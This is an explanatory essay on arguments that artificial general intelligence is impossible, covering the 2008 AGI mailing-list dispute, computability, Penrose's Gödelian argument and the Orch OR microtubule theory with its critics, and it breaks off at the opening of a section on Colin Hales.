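# Arguments that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and why critics call them repetitive

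## The mailing-list dispute of 2008 and what "impossible in principle" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. People have doubted that anyone could build one for about as long as computers have existed. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, answered nine objections to thinking machines in 1950. From 2000 onwards, much of the argument moved to two email lists, SL4 and the AGI list, where programmers, philosophers and interested amateurs discussed human-level machines at a time when few academics would do so openly.

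Members of the lists kept raising the same objections, and in October 2008 Ben Goertzel, who ran the AGI list, proposed that they stop discussing four of them. The four differ greatly, though all can be loosely grouped under "AGI is impossible". One is that no computer can reproduce the physics of the brain, and another is that AGI would cost too much.

### Two lists and a new word

SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist, ranked ideas about future technology by how much they startle people. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000 and describes its subjects as transhumanism (the movement to enhance human beings through technology), superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. A former member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from an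 older list, Extropians, so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas, and that AGI was the biggest of them. Some early messages covered more ordinary subjects. Greg A, chief executive of Fact Technologies, replied to a post of 12 March 2000 by recommending an automated voicemail service, which he rated as highly as a high-school intern doing secretarial work.

Yudkowsky moderated SL4 partly to keep old arguments from recurring. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, which announced the list's first online chat, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list and said it usually favored advanced topics over "rehashing the basics".

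Goertzel, who had trained as a mathematician and ran two software companies, set up the AGI list. He later said he started it in 2004, but its archive contains an exchange from November 2002, so he seems to have misremembered. The two lists overlapped. By 2008 Goertzel was also director of research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. He used SL4 to announce a conference on AGI, which he hoped many SL4 members would attend. Objections also passed between the lists. *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a post on SL4, appealed to the view that some systems are impossible, not merely hard, to solve mathematically.

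The term AGI was itself new. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on ambitious approaches to AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. When a list member complained in 2002 that the name made the enterprise sound more scientific than it was, Goertzel half agreed, but he saw nothing wrong with a mild name if it helped funders and journal editors take the work seriously.

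On the lists, people used "AGI" mainly to mark a contrast with "narrow AI", meaning programs that solve problems their designers specified in advance. An AGI would solve many kinds of problem, including new kinds that nobody had formulated for it. Goertzel (2008) described the aim as software "with general intelligence at the human level and ultimately beyond" in *Contemporary Approaches to Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, the summary of a talk for 31 October of that year. He did not mean a machine that can solve everything, and had told the list in 2002 that any finite system can solve only a vanishing fraction of the problems that mathematics allows one to state. A proof that no machine solves every problem therefore does not show that AGI in his sense is impossible, since no human solves every problem either.

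The field was small, and working on AGI carried some embarrassment. In Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, where he realised how many AI researchers had private AGI ambitions, or even projects, but kept quiet about them for fear of their reputations. The first full conference followed at the University of Memphis in March 2008. The conference page, AGI-08 (2008), lists 51 registrations by mid-January and more than 90 by early February, with 49 papers. The mailing list was one of the few places where people who worked alone on AGI, or had no academic post, could discuss it.

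### October 2008

Early that October, members were arguing over whether Goertzel's plan had already failed. He was leading OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI that would learn through conversation and a virtual body. Brad Paulsen objected that researchers had tried many times to reach human-level language understanding, including by giving the system a body, and had always failed. Goertzel answered that nobody had seriously tested the use of a body, because the equipment was too primitive. The humanoid robot Nao cost $20,000 and had serious trouble with the motors that move its joints. He expected adequate robots and virtual worlds in five to fifteen years. He also thought a couple of dozen people could build an AGI in five to ten years.

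Mike Tintner, who admitted that he knew little about machines or software, called that forecast baseless. He argued that AGI researchers had yet to solve a single problem of general intelligence, so they had no progress from which to project. He was right to distrust the dates, since October 2018 passed without an AGI. But Goertzel had made his forecast conditional, saying that AGI might have to wait for better supporting technology if nobody could gather that much effort through grants, industry or volunteers. The missed date is a reason to doubt Goertzel's confidence, but it is very weak evidence about whether anyone can build an AGI at all.

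To explain the slow progress, Goertzel joked that it sometimes felt as if the 2,000 people in the world who cared about AGI were moving in 4,000 directions. He hoped that OpenCog would get a good number of them moving in one. In keeping with that hope, he suggested re-focusing the list on the design and engineering of AGI systems, and named four kinds of argument that bored him: that AGI would need strange physics, that human creativity has some ill-defined special quality, that the "complex systems problem" stands in the way, and that the task would take billions of people and quadrillions of dollars. Regular members had been making all four, with Colin Hales arguing from the physics of the brain, Tintner from creativity, Richard Loosemore from complex systems and Matt Mahoney from cost.

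Goertzel's boredom with the objections did not refute them, and he had never claimed to have refuted the one from physics. He had met that kind of objection on the list in 2002, when David Noziglia told him that researchers could build and coordinate intelligent tools but could not take the next step, because what they really wanted was artificial consciousness, which nobody could construct out of computer programs. Goertzel replied that he had once believed the same but had changed his mind after reading nearly everything in print on the question. He expected consciousness to "come along for free" with general intelligence. Neither man had an experiment to offer, so an engineer could reasonably conclude that more emails would not settle the matter. Goertzel's emails in 2008 closed with Samuel Johnson's remark that people who must first overcome every possible objection will never attempt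 anything.

Two of the members whose arguments he had listed argued that month for more criticism. Hales, who had joined recently, thought the list fell short of science because he saw no agreed tests and no debate that members could check against an explicit theory. He argued that the theoretical basis of AGI was still an open question across several disciplines, so a serious forum should have rival approaches competing for the evidence and should draw in neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists. Without that competition, he thought, the list would end up "marginalised as a club of some kind", whose members had assumed that their favourite technique would lead to AGI.

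Tintner also thought that people clearly should criticise incomplete work. A detective with half a theory of a murder wants to hear about the evidence he has missed, and an inventor with half a machine wants to hear about better ways to arrange the parts. Tintner said AGI designs were in a worse state because they were non-functioning rather than just incomplete. He compared them to motorbikes whose builders hope they will turn out to be aeroplanes, though none has ever left the ground. The builders gladly explained how their engines worked but avoided saying which problems the machines could solve. In his view, they could find out only through criticism whether they had the wrong kind of machine.

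The way Goertzel ran the conferences was an answer of sorts. He told Muehlhauser that he had wanted them to be an "intellectually free-for-all", open to every approach. Yet the call for papers for AGI-08 favoured projects with a concrete engineering plan and some results, although it left room for pure theory. He was neutral among ways of building an AGI, but much less patient with the question of whether one can be built. It is hard to separate that question from the question of how to build one. Hales had told the list that he had a completely different approach to AGI, which makes him a rival builder as much as a doubter. He and Tintner both wanted a statement of what a system should do and a test of whether it does it, which are an ordinary part of engineering.

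### Computability and the Church–Turing thesis

Most people on the lists who thought AGI possible relied, openly or not, on an argument about computation. Something is computable if a computer could work it out by a step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. Long multiplication is an example, since anyone who follows the rules gets the answer without needing insight.

In 1936 Turing gave this idea an exact form. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of symbol and machine state, a rule specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next. Turing proved that a single "universal" machine can simulate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. Modern general-purpose computers are universal in this sense, apart from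 their limited memory.

He also proved that no such machine can solve certain well-defined problems. The best known, in its modern form, is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, a programmer could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong either way and cannot exist.

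The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by a step-by-step procedure. It can't be proved in the ordinary sense, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion. But mathematicians have proved that several definitions of computability from the 1930s, including Turing's and that of the American logician Alonzo Church, cover exactly the same functions, even though they looked quite different. Almost everyone accepts the thesis because of that agreement and because nobody has found a counterexample since.

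The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can do by following rules, and a brain or a storm need not be following any. People often take it to mean that a computer can simulate anything in nature, but that is a separate and stronger claim. This claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any physical system to any desired accuracy. Whether it is true depends on the laws of physics. The logician Robin Gandy proved a limited version in 1980, for machines that work in discrete, deterministic steps and whose parts have a minimum size and affect one another at a limited speed. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary wave equation can lead from a computable starting state to one that no computer can calculate. Their example shows that a familiar equation does not by itself guarantee computability, though it needs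 a starting wave less smooth than physicists normally assume, so few people expect to meet one in a laboratory.

### From physics to a simulated brain

The usual argument that AGI is possible in principle is that physics is computable, so a computer could simulate a brain. The argument has five steps, and some are better supported than others.

1. The brain is a physical system, and nothing outside physics takes part in its thinking. This is an assumption. Neuroscience gives it a great deal of support, but someone who believes in an immaterial soul will stop here.
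2. The physical laws that matter for thinking are computable. This too is an assumption, though a well-supported one. Quantum mechanics is no obstacle in itself, because an ordinary computer can calculate the odds of each outcome, if very slowly, and draw outcomes at random to match. The gap lies in physics that nobody yet has, such as a full theory of quantum gravity, and the physicist Roger Penrose places his objection there.
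3. An approximation is good enough. Computers store numbers to a finite number of digits, and small errors can grow until a simulated brain drifts away from the particular brain it started as. Defenders reply that real brains are warm and noisy and go on thinking regardless, so that the simulation only has to do what such a brain might have done. That is plausible, but again an assumption.
4. Some program therefore responds to the world as a human brain might, and a universal computer with enough memory can run it. If the first three steps hold, this follows, and the part about the universal computer is Turing's theorem.
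5. A machine running that program is an AGI. This is true by definition as long as AGI means the ability to do certain tasks. Noziglia, who was asking for consciousness, would not have accepted it. Nor does Hales, who argues that a simulation of a brain does not replicate what the brain does.

The conclusion is only that a suitable program exists, in the sense that a thousand-digit prime number exists before anyone has found it. It doesn't show how to write the program, how to measure a brain in enough detail to copy it, or how to pay for the computer.

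If one of the steps fails, it doesn't follow that AGI is impossible either. Suppose neurons do use a process that no Turing machine can compute. Engineers might still reach the same abilities with a program that works nothing like a brain, much as aircraft fly without flapping. They might also learn to build the uncomputable process into a new kind of machine, which would be an AGI without being a digital computer. To prove AGI impossible in principle, an objector has to rule out both of these possibilities as well.

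In 2002 Goertzel gave the list a different argument, which did not depend on brains. He drew on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. If intelligence is treated as success at maximising some measurable quantity while interacting with an environment, AIXI describes how to choose the best actions, but doing so would need infinite computing power. Hutter's limited version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a length *l* that take at most a time *t* over each decision. Roughly, it does at least as well as any program within those limits whose estimates of its own success AIXItl can prove sound. Its computing time per decision grows as *t* × 2^*l*, because it has to consider every candidate. With programs of just 300 bits, there are about 10^90 candidates, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

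Goertzel concluded that, for anyone who accepts that kind of definition, creating AGI is basically a problem of using time and memory efficiently. He allowed that AGI might be possible in principle on ordinary computers, but that only machines exploiting Penrose's unknown physics could achieve it within the limits of the physical universe. He very strongly doubted this, but wrote that "we have no way of ruling such a possibility out mathematically".

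### Three claims under one word

Goertzel's caution depends on a distinction that is often unclear in arguments about AGI. When people call something impossible, they may be making any of three claims.

Something is impossible in principle if logic, mathematics or physical law rules it out, regardless of time, money, skill or method. A program that solves the halting problem for every program is impossible in this sense.

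A task is practically impossible if logic and physics allow it but it would take more time, money or computing power than anyone could realistically have. One example is writing out every possible game of chess. The rules make the number of games finite, so a complete list could exist, but the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that it would have about 10^120 entries.

Method-relative impossibility means that one way of doing something must fail, but other ways are not ruled out. The French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no one can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Two marks on the straightedge make it easy, as the ancient Greeks knew.

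Of the four arguments that bored Goertzel, only the one from strange physics looks like a candidate for impossibility in principle, and even that one may apply only to digital computers. Loosemore told the list that his argument was about how researchers should build an AGI. He claimed that if intelligent systems are of a certain sort, the methods then in use cannot produce them, which leaves open whether other methods could. Mahoney, in a later message about his own results, granted that "none of this disproves the possibility of other, less expensive routes to AGI", so his claim is about cost. Tintner's argument is harder to classify. He sometimes wrote as though no program could be creative, but he also told the list that AGI would work only if the sciences and the arts joined forces, which is advice on how to build one.

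The claims also differ in what evidence would count against them. One working AGI would refute the claim that AGI is impossible in principle, but it would refute a method-relative claim only if its builders had used that method. Estimates of cost can go out of date without being refuted, since they depend on the price of computing and the efficiency of known algorithms. The evidence needed also depends on what the objector means by AGI. In his introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Pei Wang, who founded the field's journal with Goertzel's support, puts "What is AGI, accurately specified?" ahead of whether anyone can build it. He complains that many people now treat AGI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as the same thing. Someone who does so may mistake a limit on language models, which are only one method, for a limit on AGI.

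## Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem and unknown physics

The strange physics on Goertzel's list comes mainly from Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on black holes. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Because mathematicians have physical brains, he concluded that physics must include a process no computer can calculate. No known process qualifies, so he proposed a new one. If he is right, the usual argument for AGI fails at its second step, which assumes that the physical laws relevant to thinking are computable.

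Critics have mostly attacked the logic. Nine of them reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* for a symposium in the journal *Psyche*, and Penrose (1996) remarked in his reply that they had said little about his physics and almost nothing about his biology. He thought there were separate reasons to expect new physics, but for the sake of argument he was willing to let the case for it depend on the logic alone.

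### Gödel's theorem and the case against machines

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, all precise enough that a computer could list the theorems. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system can express elementary arithmetic, then some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in that system. This is his first incompleteness theorem.

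Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs could be written as statements about numbers. He could then construct a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If G did have a proof, the system could verify it by arithmetic and would therefore also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, which makes G true. Adding G as an axiom does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

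Penrose uses a version of Gödel's theorem about Turing machines. He considers only statements that a particular computation never stops, which cover much of mathematics, though not all of it. Fermat's last theorem, for example, amounts to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample would run forever.

 

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned Gödel's theorem against mechanical minds in 1961. In a passage quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), he stressed that the system cannot prove these formulae but that they are ones "which we can see to be true". Penrose had drawn a similar moral as a graduate student, when he sat in on a logic course at Cambridge in 1952–53. Until then he had leaned towards the view that thinking is computation, and had worried that some truths might lie beyond human reason. He came away believing that people can go beyond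 any set of rules they trust. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning. If my brain works like a computer program, some such system exists.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So I see that F is sound.
3. A sound system is consistent, so I see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove that sentence.
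5. I can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1. No formal system captures my reasoning, and neither does any computer program.

Step 4 is a theorem, and step 3 follows from step 2. Critics have concentrated on step 2.

### Knowing which system one is

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) considers what would follow if a sound system F captured people's reasoning. He points out that F could prove that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but could not prove that F is consistent. People whose reasoning matched F would likewise see that the conditional is true, but not that the Gödel sentence itself is. This is unsurprising, because F might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody can tell by inspection whether a system of that size is consistent.

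Step 2 depends on knowing that F is the right system, which introspection does not reveal. Neuroscientists might discover it by studying brains, but that information would come from outside F. Gödel's theorem does not rule out using F and that information together to prove F's Gödel sentence.

Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* that the formal system F would consist of axioms and rules, each of which a mathematician could recognise as valid, since mathematicians do not rely on rules they find dubious. Chalmers objects that a program simulating a brain looks nothing like that, because it takes in a statement and eventually outputs a yes or a no. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program.

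One of Penrose's two replies is that mathematicians are doing what they think they are doing. They explain their methods to one another, so he argues that the methods ought to be knowable, and that an unfathomable underlying algorithm would make their explanations irrelevant. This plausibly describes how mathematicians justify their results, but it does not show what their brains do when they find a proof convincing.

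In his other reply, Penrose questions where an unknowable algorithm could have come from. It would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions made no difference to our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks evolution instead favoured a general, non-computable quality of understanding, but a believer in AGI can say the same of a general, computable ability to reason. He also argues that engineers who trained a mathematical robot would know their training procedures and could work out a formal system from them, even if the finished robot were too complicated to follow. But his argument requires knowing that everything the system proves is true, and knowing how the system came about does not establish that.

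Gödel could not rule out a machine that matched human mathematical insight and whose soundness no human could see. Penrose calls this very far-fetched, but he does not call it illogical. On this point, then, he argues that such a machine is implausible, which does not prove that AGI is impossible in principle.

### Mathematicians who make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people often contradict themselves. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, raised this objection in *Penrose is Wrong* (1995), as Turing seems to have done before him. McDermott's examples were Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem and Gottlob Frege's attempt to found mathematics on a theory of sets that turned out to be inconsistent.

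Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes by appealing to a standard that does not depend on any one person. His argument is about what people can, in principle, see to be true. He adds that if human mathematics were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse too.

That is a fair defence of mathematics, but it shifts the argument from actual mathematicians to an ideal one. Penrose asks whether real mathematicians might be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, and grants that this may seem "not unreasonable". He then asks how computational beings could get anywhere near such an ideal. But computer programs already do something similar with the halting problem, which many of them answer correctly in a great many cases even though no program can solve it in general. An AGI would only have to match actual people, so the non-computability of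 an ideal mathematician would not rule it out.

Chalmers thinks people probably have a sound underlying competence, so he does not answer Penrose by appealing to human error. He thinks that answer concedes too much, because it would mean that no sound system could duplicate some parts of human arithmetic.

### The argument from "I am F"

Chalmers thought that most reviewers had missed a better argument near the end of Penrose's third chapter, one that does not require anyone to inspect F. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I am sound, so F is sound. Add the statement "I am F" to F and call the result F′. If the supposition is true, F′ is also sound, because adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, and I can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ has all my reasoning and the same supposition, so it should reach the same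 conclusion, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. So I am not F, and the same argument applies to any other formal system.

With help from Daryl McCullough, another of the reviewers, Chalmers traced the contradiction to the assumption that we know we are sound. For any reasoner that can do arithmetic and think about its own beliefs, Gödel's method yields a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believes S, it believes that it does not believe S. It also knows its own beliefs, so it believes that it does believe S, and has contradicted itself. The reasoner can follow this argument, so if it is certain that it never contradicts itself, it will conclude that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is S, so it now believes S and has contradicted itself.

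This derivation doesn't require the reasoner to be a computer, so a non-computable mind that was certain of its own consistency would face the same problem. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose replies that the trouble comes from letting the reasoner judge every kind of sentence. He imagines an oracle that is right about every claim that a computation never stops, and that announces nothing else. It can privately trust itself without contradiction because S is not such a claim, so the oracle never has to judge it. The example shows that a limited self-trust can be consistent. But Penrose stipulates that the oracle is right, and he cannot do the same for people. They would have to be certain of every such claim they might ever accept, including claims reached by reasoning about hypothetical systems like F′, and Penrose has not shown that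 they are entitled to that certainty.

The logician Solomon Feferman described technical slips in the book in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). Penrose accepted the corrections but said they left his main argument intact. He also noted that none of the reviewers disputed his more cautious conclusion, that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers explicitly accepts this conclusion, since it allows that mathematicians may use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. The stronger claim has not persuaded the field. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) observes that no proof that cognition is non-computable has gained the general acceptance of the proof that the halting problem is non-computable.

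### Why Penrose needs new physics

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classes the Gödelian argument as an objection to digital consciousness. But Penrose also holds that no computer can even simulate what the brain does, a stronger claim than Colin Hales's argument that simulating a brain does not reproduce it. He expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. This prediction bears directly on AGI because it concerns what machines can do, and machines that did mathematics as well as people would count against it.

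The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995), questioned whether a mathematical argument of this kind could establish anything about physics. By Penrose's account, Maudlin's objection is that a person produces only a finite amount of output in a lifetime, and some program could produce any finite output. Penrose replies that astronomers also have finitely many observations of the planets, yet nobody abandons theories of the solar system for that reason. A program that stored answers to every possible question would also have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated. Penrose is right that such a program explains nothing, but no finite record of behaviour can prove that its source was non-computable. He concedes that direct experiment alone could not settle the question. Physicists would need a well-tested theory whose mathematics turned out to be non-computable.

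Existing theories do not seem to help Penrose, since quantum mechanics is computable. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. An ordinary computer can work out what *n* qubits will do by keeping track of about 2^*n* numbers. This soon becomes hopelessly slow, but given enough time, an ordinary computer can solve any problem a quantum computer can. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson writes that if the observable universe amounts to a finite collection of qubits, an ordinary computer could simulate it to high precision in roughly 2^(10^122) steps. That is far too many to carry out in practice, but the simulation is possible in principle.

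Penrose therefore looks to a gap in quantum theory. Left alone, a quantum system evolves smoothly and can enter a superposition, a combination of several states at once. When someone measures it, they find only one of those states, with a probability given by the theory. Penrose considers these two rules inconsistent and expects a deeper theory to replace them. In his proposal, called objective reduction, a superposition of a mass in two places is also a superposition of two shapes of spacetime. This combination is unstable and after a while reduces to one of the two shapes, even without a measurement.

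Chance alone would not make this process non-computable, so Penrose proposes that a non-computable element determines which state results. He says his reasons for expecting this are far from conclusive, and similar proposals by other physicists treat the outcome as purely random.

Penrose's argument also makes the missing physical theory harder to find. Gödel-style reasoning applies to a machine with an oracle for the halting problem, to a machine with an oracle for the first machine's halting problem, and so on through a very long series of increasingly powerful machines. Penrose accepts that human understanding must lie beyond all of these, so a merely non-computable theory would not be enough.

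### Quantum collapse in microtubules

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this could happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow protein cylinders 24 nanometres across that act as scaffolding inside cells. Their walls consist of 13 columns of the protein tubulin. In the theory that Penrose and Hameroff developed in the 1990s, called orchestrated objective reduction or "Orch OR", each tubulin can be in two states at once. Superpositions build up across many tubulins until they reach a threshold and collapse, and the outcome influences the connections between neurons. Early versions described the two states as shapes of the protein. *Neuronal Microtubules and Radiofrequency Waves* (2026) describes them as orientations of the protein's electric dipole (its separation of positive and negative charge). It also gives Hameroff's figure of about 40 conscious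 moments a second.

The time before collapse is roughly

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Roughly, E_G measures how much work it would take to pull the two arrangements apart against their own gravity. More mass in superposition means a larger E_G and a quicker collapse. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give a time of half a second for a billion tubulins, or about a thousand neurons if a tenth of the tubulin in each takes part. Forty collapses a second would allow only 25 milliseconds each. If the energy grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, that takes about 20 billion of them.

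A superposition has to last that long for the theory to work, and brains are warm and wet. Decoherence is the loss of quantum behaviour when a system interacts with its surroundings, and nearby ions and water molecules cause it very quickly. The physicist Max Tegmark worked out how quickly. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, began with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, which puts about a million sodium ions on both sides of a membrane at once. Collisions would destroy that superposition in about 10^−20 seconds. For microtubules he used the formula

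τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Here *a* is the distance to the nearest surrounding ion, *m* is the ion's mass, *kT* is the thermal energy, *N* is the number of charges in superposition, *g* is the constant in the law of electrical force, *q* is the charge of an electron, and *s* is the distance between the superposed positions. The answer was about 10^−13 seconds. Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second, which is more than ten orders of magnitude longer, so Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system.

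Hagan and colleagues agreed with Tegmark about neurons, which play no such role in Orch OR, but argued that he had analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He had assumed a separation *s* of at least 24 nanometres, whereas Orch OR needs atomic nuclei to move only about their own width. Because *s* is in the denominator of his formula, this change alone lengthens the time about ten-million-fold. They also treated tubulin as a dipole instead of a bare charge and accounted for water weakening electrical forces. Together, these changes gave a time of 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. If ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield bundles of microtubules, the time rises to 10–100 milliseconds. They noted that Tegmark's formula gives shorter times at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters find.

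Their corrections show that Tegmark's figure does not rule out Orch OR. But their longest decoherence times depend on shielding that nobody had measured. They also assume the dipole of a single tubulin, while the theory needs billions in superposition at once, and in Tegmark's formula more charge means faster decoherence. Rosa and Faber (2004), in *Quantum Models of Mind*, found Orch OR incompatible with decoherence but did not think Tegmark had ruled out every quantum account of the brain.

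### Rats, anaesthetics and ultraviolet light

Researchers can test part of the theory with anaesthetics, which remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain working. If anaesthetics act on microtubules, another drug that binds to microtubules might interfere with their effect. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) injected male rats with either epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, or an inactive liquid. They then gave the rats 4% isoflurane and timed how long each took to stop righting itself when placed on its back.

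Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the experiment, reports in *Conscious active inference II* (2025) that rats took an average of 69 seconds longer after the drug than before it. The effect was large, at 1.9 standard deviations. He adds that a later study in mice confirmed the interaction, and that surgical patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy were slightly resistant to anaesthesia, although most of these drugs reach the brain poorly. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026), a critical review, also describes the rat result as broadly replicated.

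These experiments are decent evidence that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but much weaker evidence that quantum effects are. Neurons carry supplies to their synapses along microtubules, and *Macroscopic quantum effects in the brain* (2025) suggests that anaesthetics disrupt this transport and so reduce the release of glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal. Supporters of Orch OR reply in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) that decades of work on receptors and ion channels have produced no unified explanation of anaesthesia. That keeps their theory possible but doesn't support it over the transport explanation.

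Other experiments study how light energy moves through microtubules. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and can pass the energy to its neighbours. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) describes an experiment in which this energy travelled 6.6 nanometres through microtubules in solution. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and to 5.8 with isoflurane. The effect is real, but even the longest of these distances is shorter than a single tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres long.

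Groups of tryptophans may also emit light cooperatively, an effect called superradiance. Gassab and Craddock (2026), in *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*, compared simulations of this effect with measurements of how much absorbed light the proteins re-emit. In simulations reported in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026), the quantum coordination spread across the whole lattice of a perfectly regular microtubule but broke up into small patches with realistic disorder.

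None of this amounts to the coherence that Orch OR needs. A March 2026 review, *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, found no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature. In October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* still called for direct measurements and proposed testing whether anaesthetics weaken the cooperative light emission reversibly, and more strongly at higher doses.

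Even a clear success would leave Penrose's main claim untested. Researchers simulate superradiance on ordinary computers using standard quantum mechanics, so finding it in neurons would show that brains use computable quantum effects. Evidence of gravitational collapse would go further, but a computer can also imitate a random collapse. If physicists did find a non-computable process, engineers might use it. *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* takes Penrose's argument as a reason to build AGI on non-computable physics.

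### Undecidability in physics

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) apply the Gödelian argument to the universe instead of minds. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms. If it is consistent and can express arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements in its language have no proof in the theory. They hold that such statements correspond to physical facts, for example about the detailed states of black holes. From this they infer that nature must contain something non-algorithmic, which they represent by adding to the theory a "truth predicate" that no computer can generate. Since any simulation runs an algorithm, they conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation.

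They support this with known results, such as the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum material theorists can describe, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up. But that proof concerns idealised materials of infinite size, and it does not show that any finite piece of matter behaves in a way a computer could not calculate.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) objects that Faizal and colleagues confuse what a theory can prove with what a process can do. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under simple rules. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down, but a computer can still run the game one step at a time because no step depends on the answer. To show that nobody could simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process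 that must solve an undecidable problem to continue, and nobody has found one. The objection seems decisive against the argument as they stated it.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) defended their position against a different commentator in *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument"*. They say that their claim is about nature, not human minds, and that it does not depend on Orch OR. They argue that critics of Penrose can suppose that human reasoning is inconsistent, but nobody can sensibly suppose that reality is. This does not answer Redden's objection, because the Game of Life is consistent and still raises questions that no algorithm can settle. The paper would in any case bear on AGI only if human thought used the non-algorithmic part of nature, and Faizal and colleagues take no position on whether it does.

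## Colin Hales's argument that simulating a brain does not reproduce it

Like Penrose, Colin Hales, an engineer and neuroscientist at the University of Melbourne, argues from the physics of the brain, but he thinks the brain gets its abilities from ordinary electromagnetism rather than unknown physics. He also thinks a computer that calculates what a brain does is not doing the same thing as the brain. His argument depends on distinguishing simulation, which calculates how a system behaves, from replication, which builds another system with the same physical processes.

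Hales believes that people can build an AGI by replication, and he has spent years designing chips for the purpose. He denies only that a program on a digital computer could ever be an AGI, but that rules out the method nearly everyone in the field uses.

### A model of intelligence

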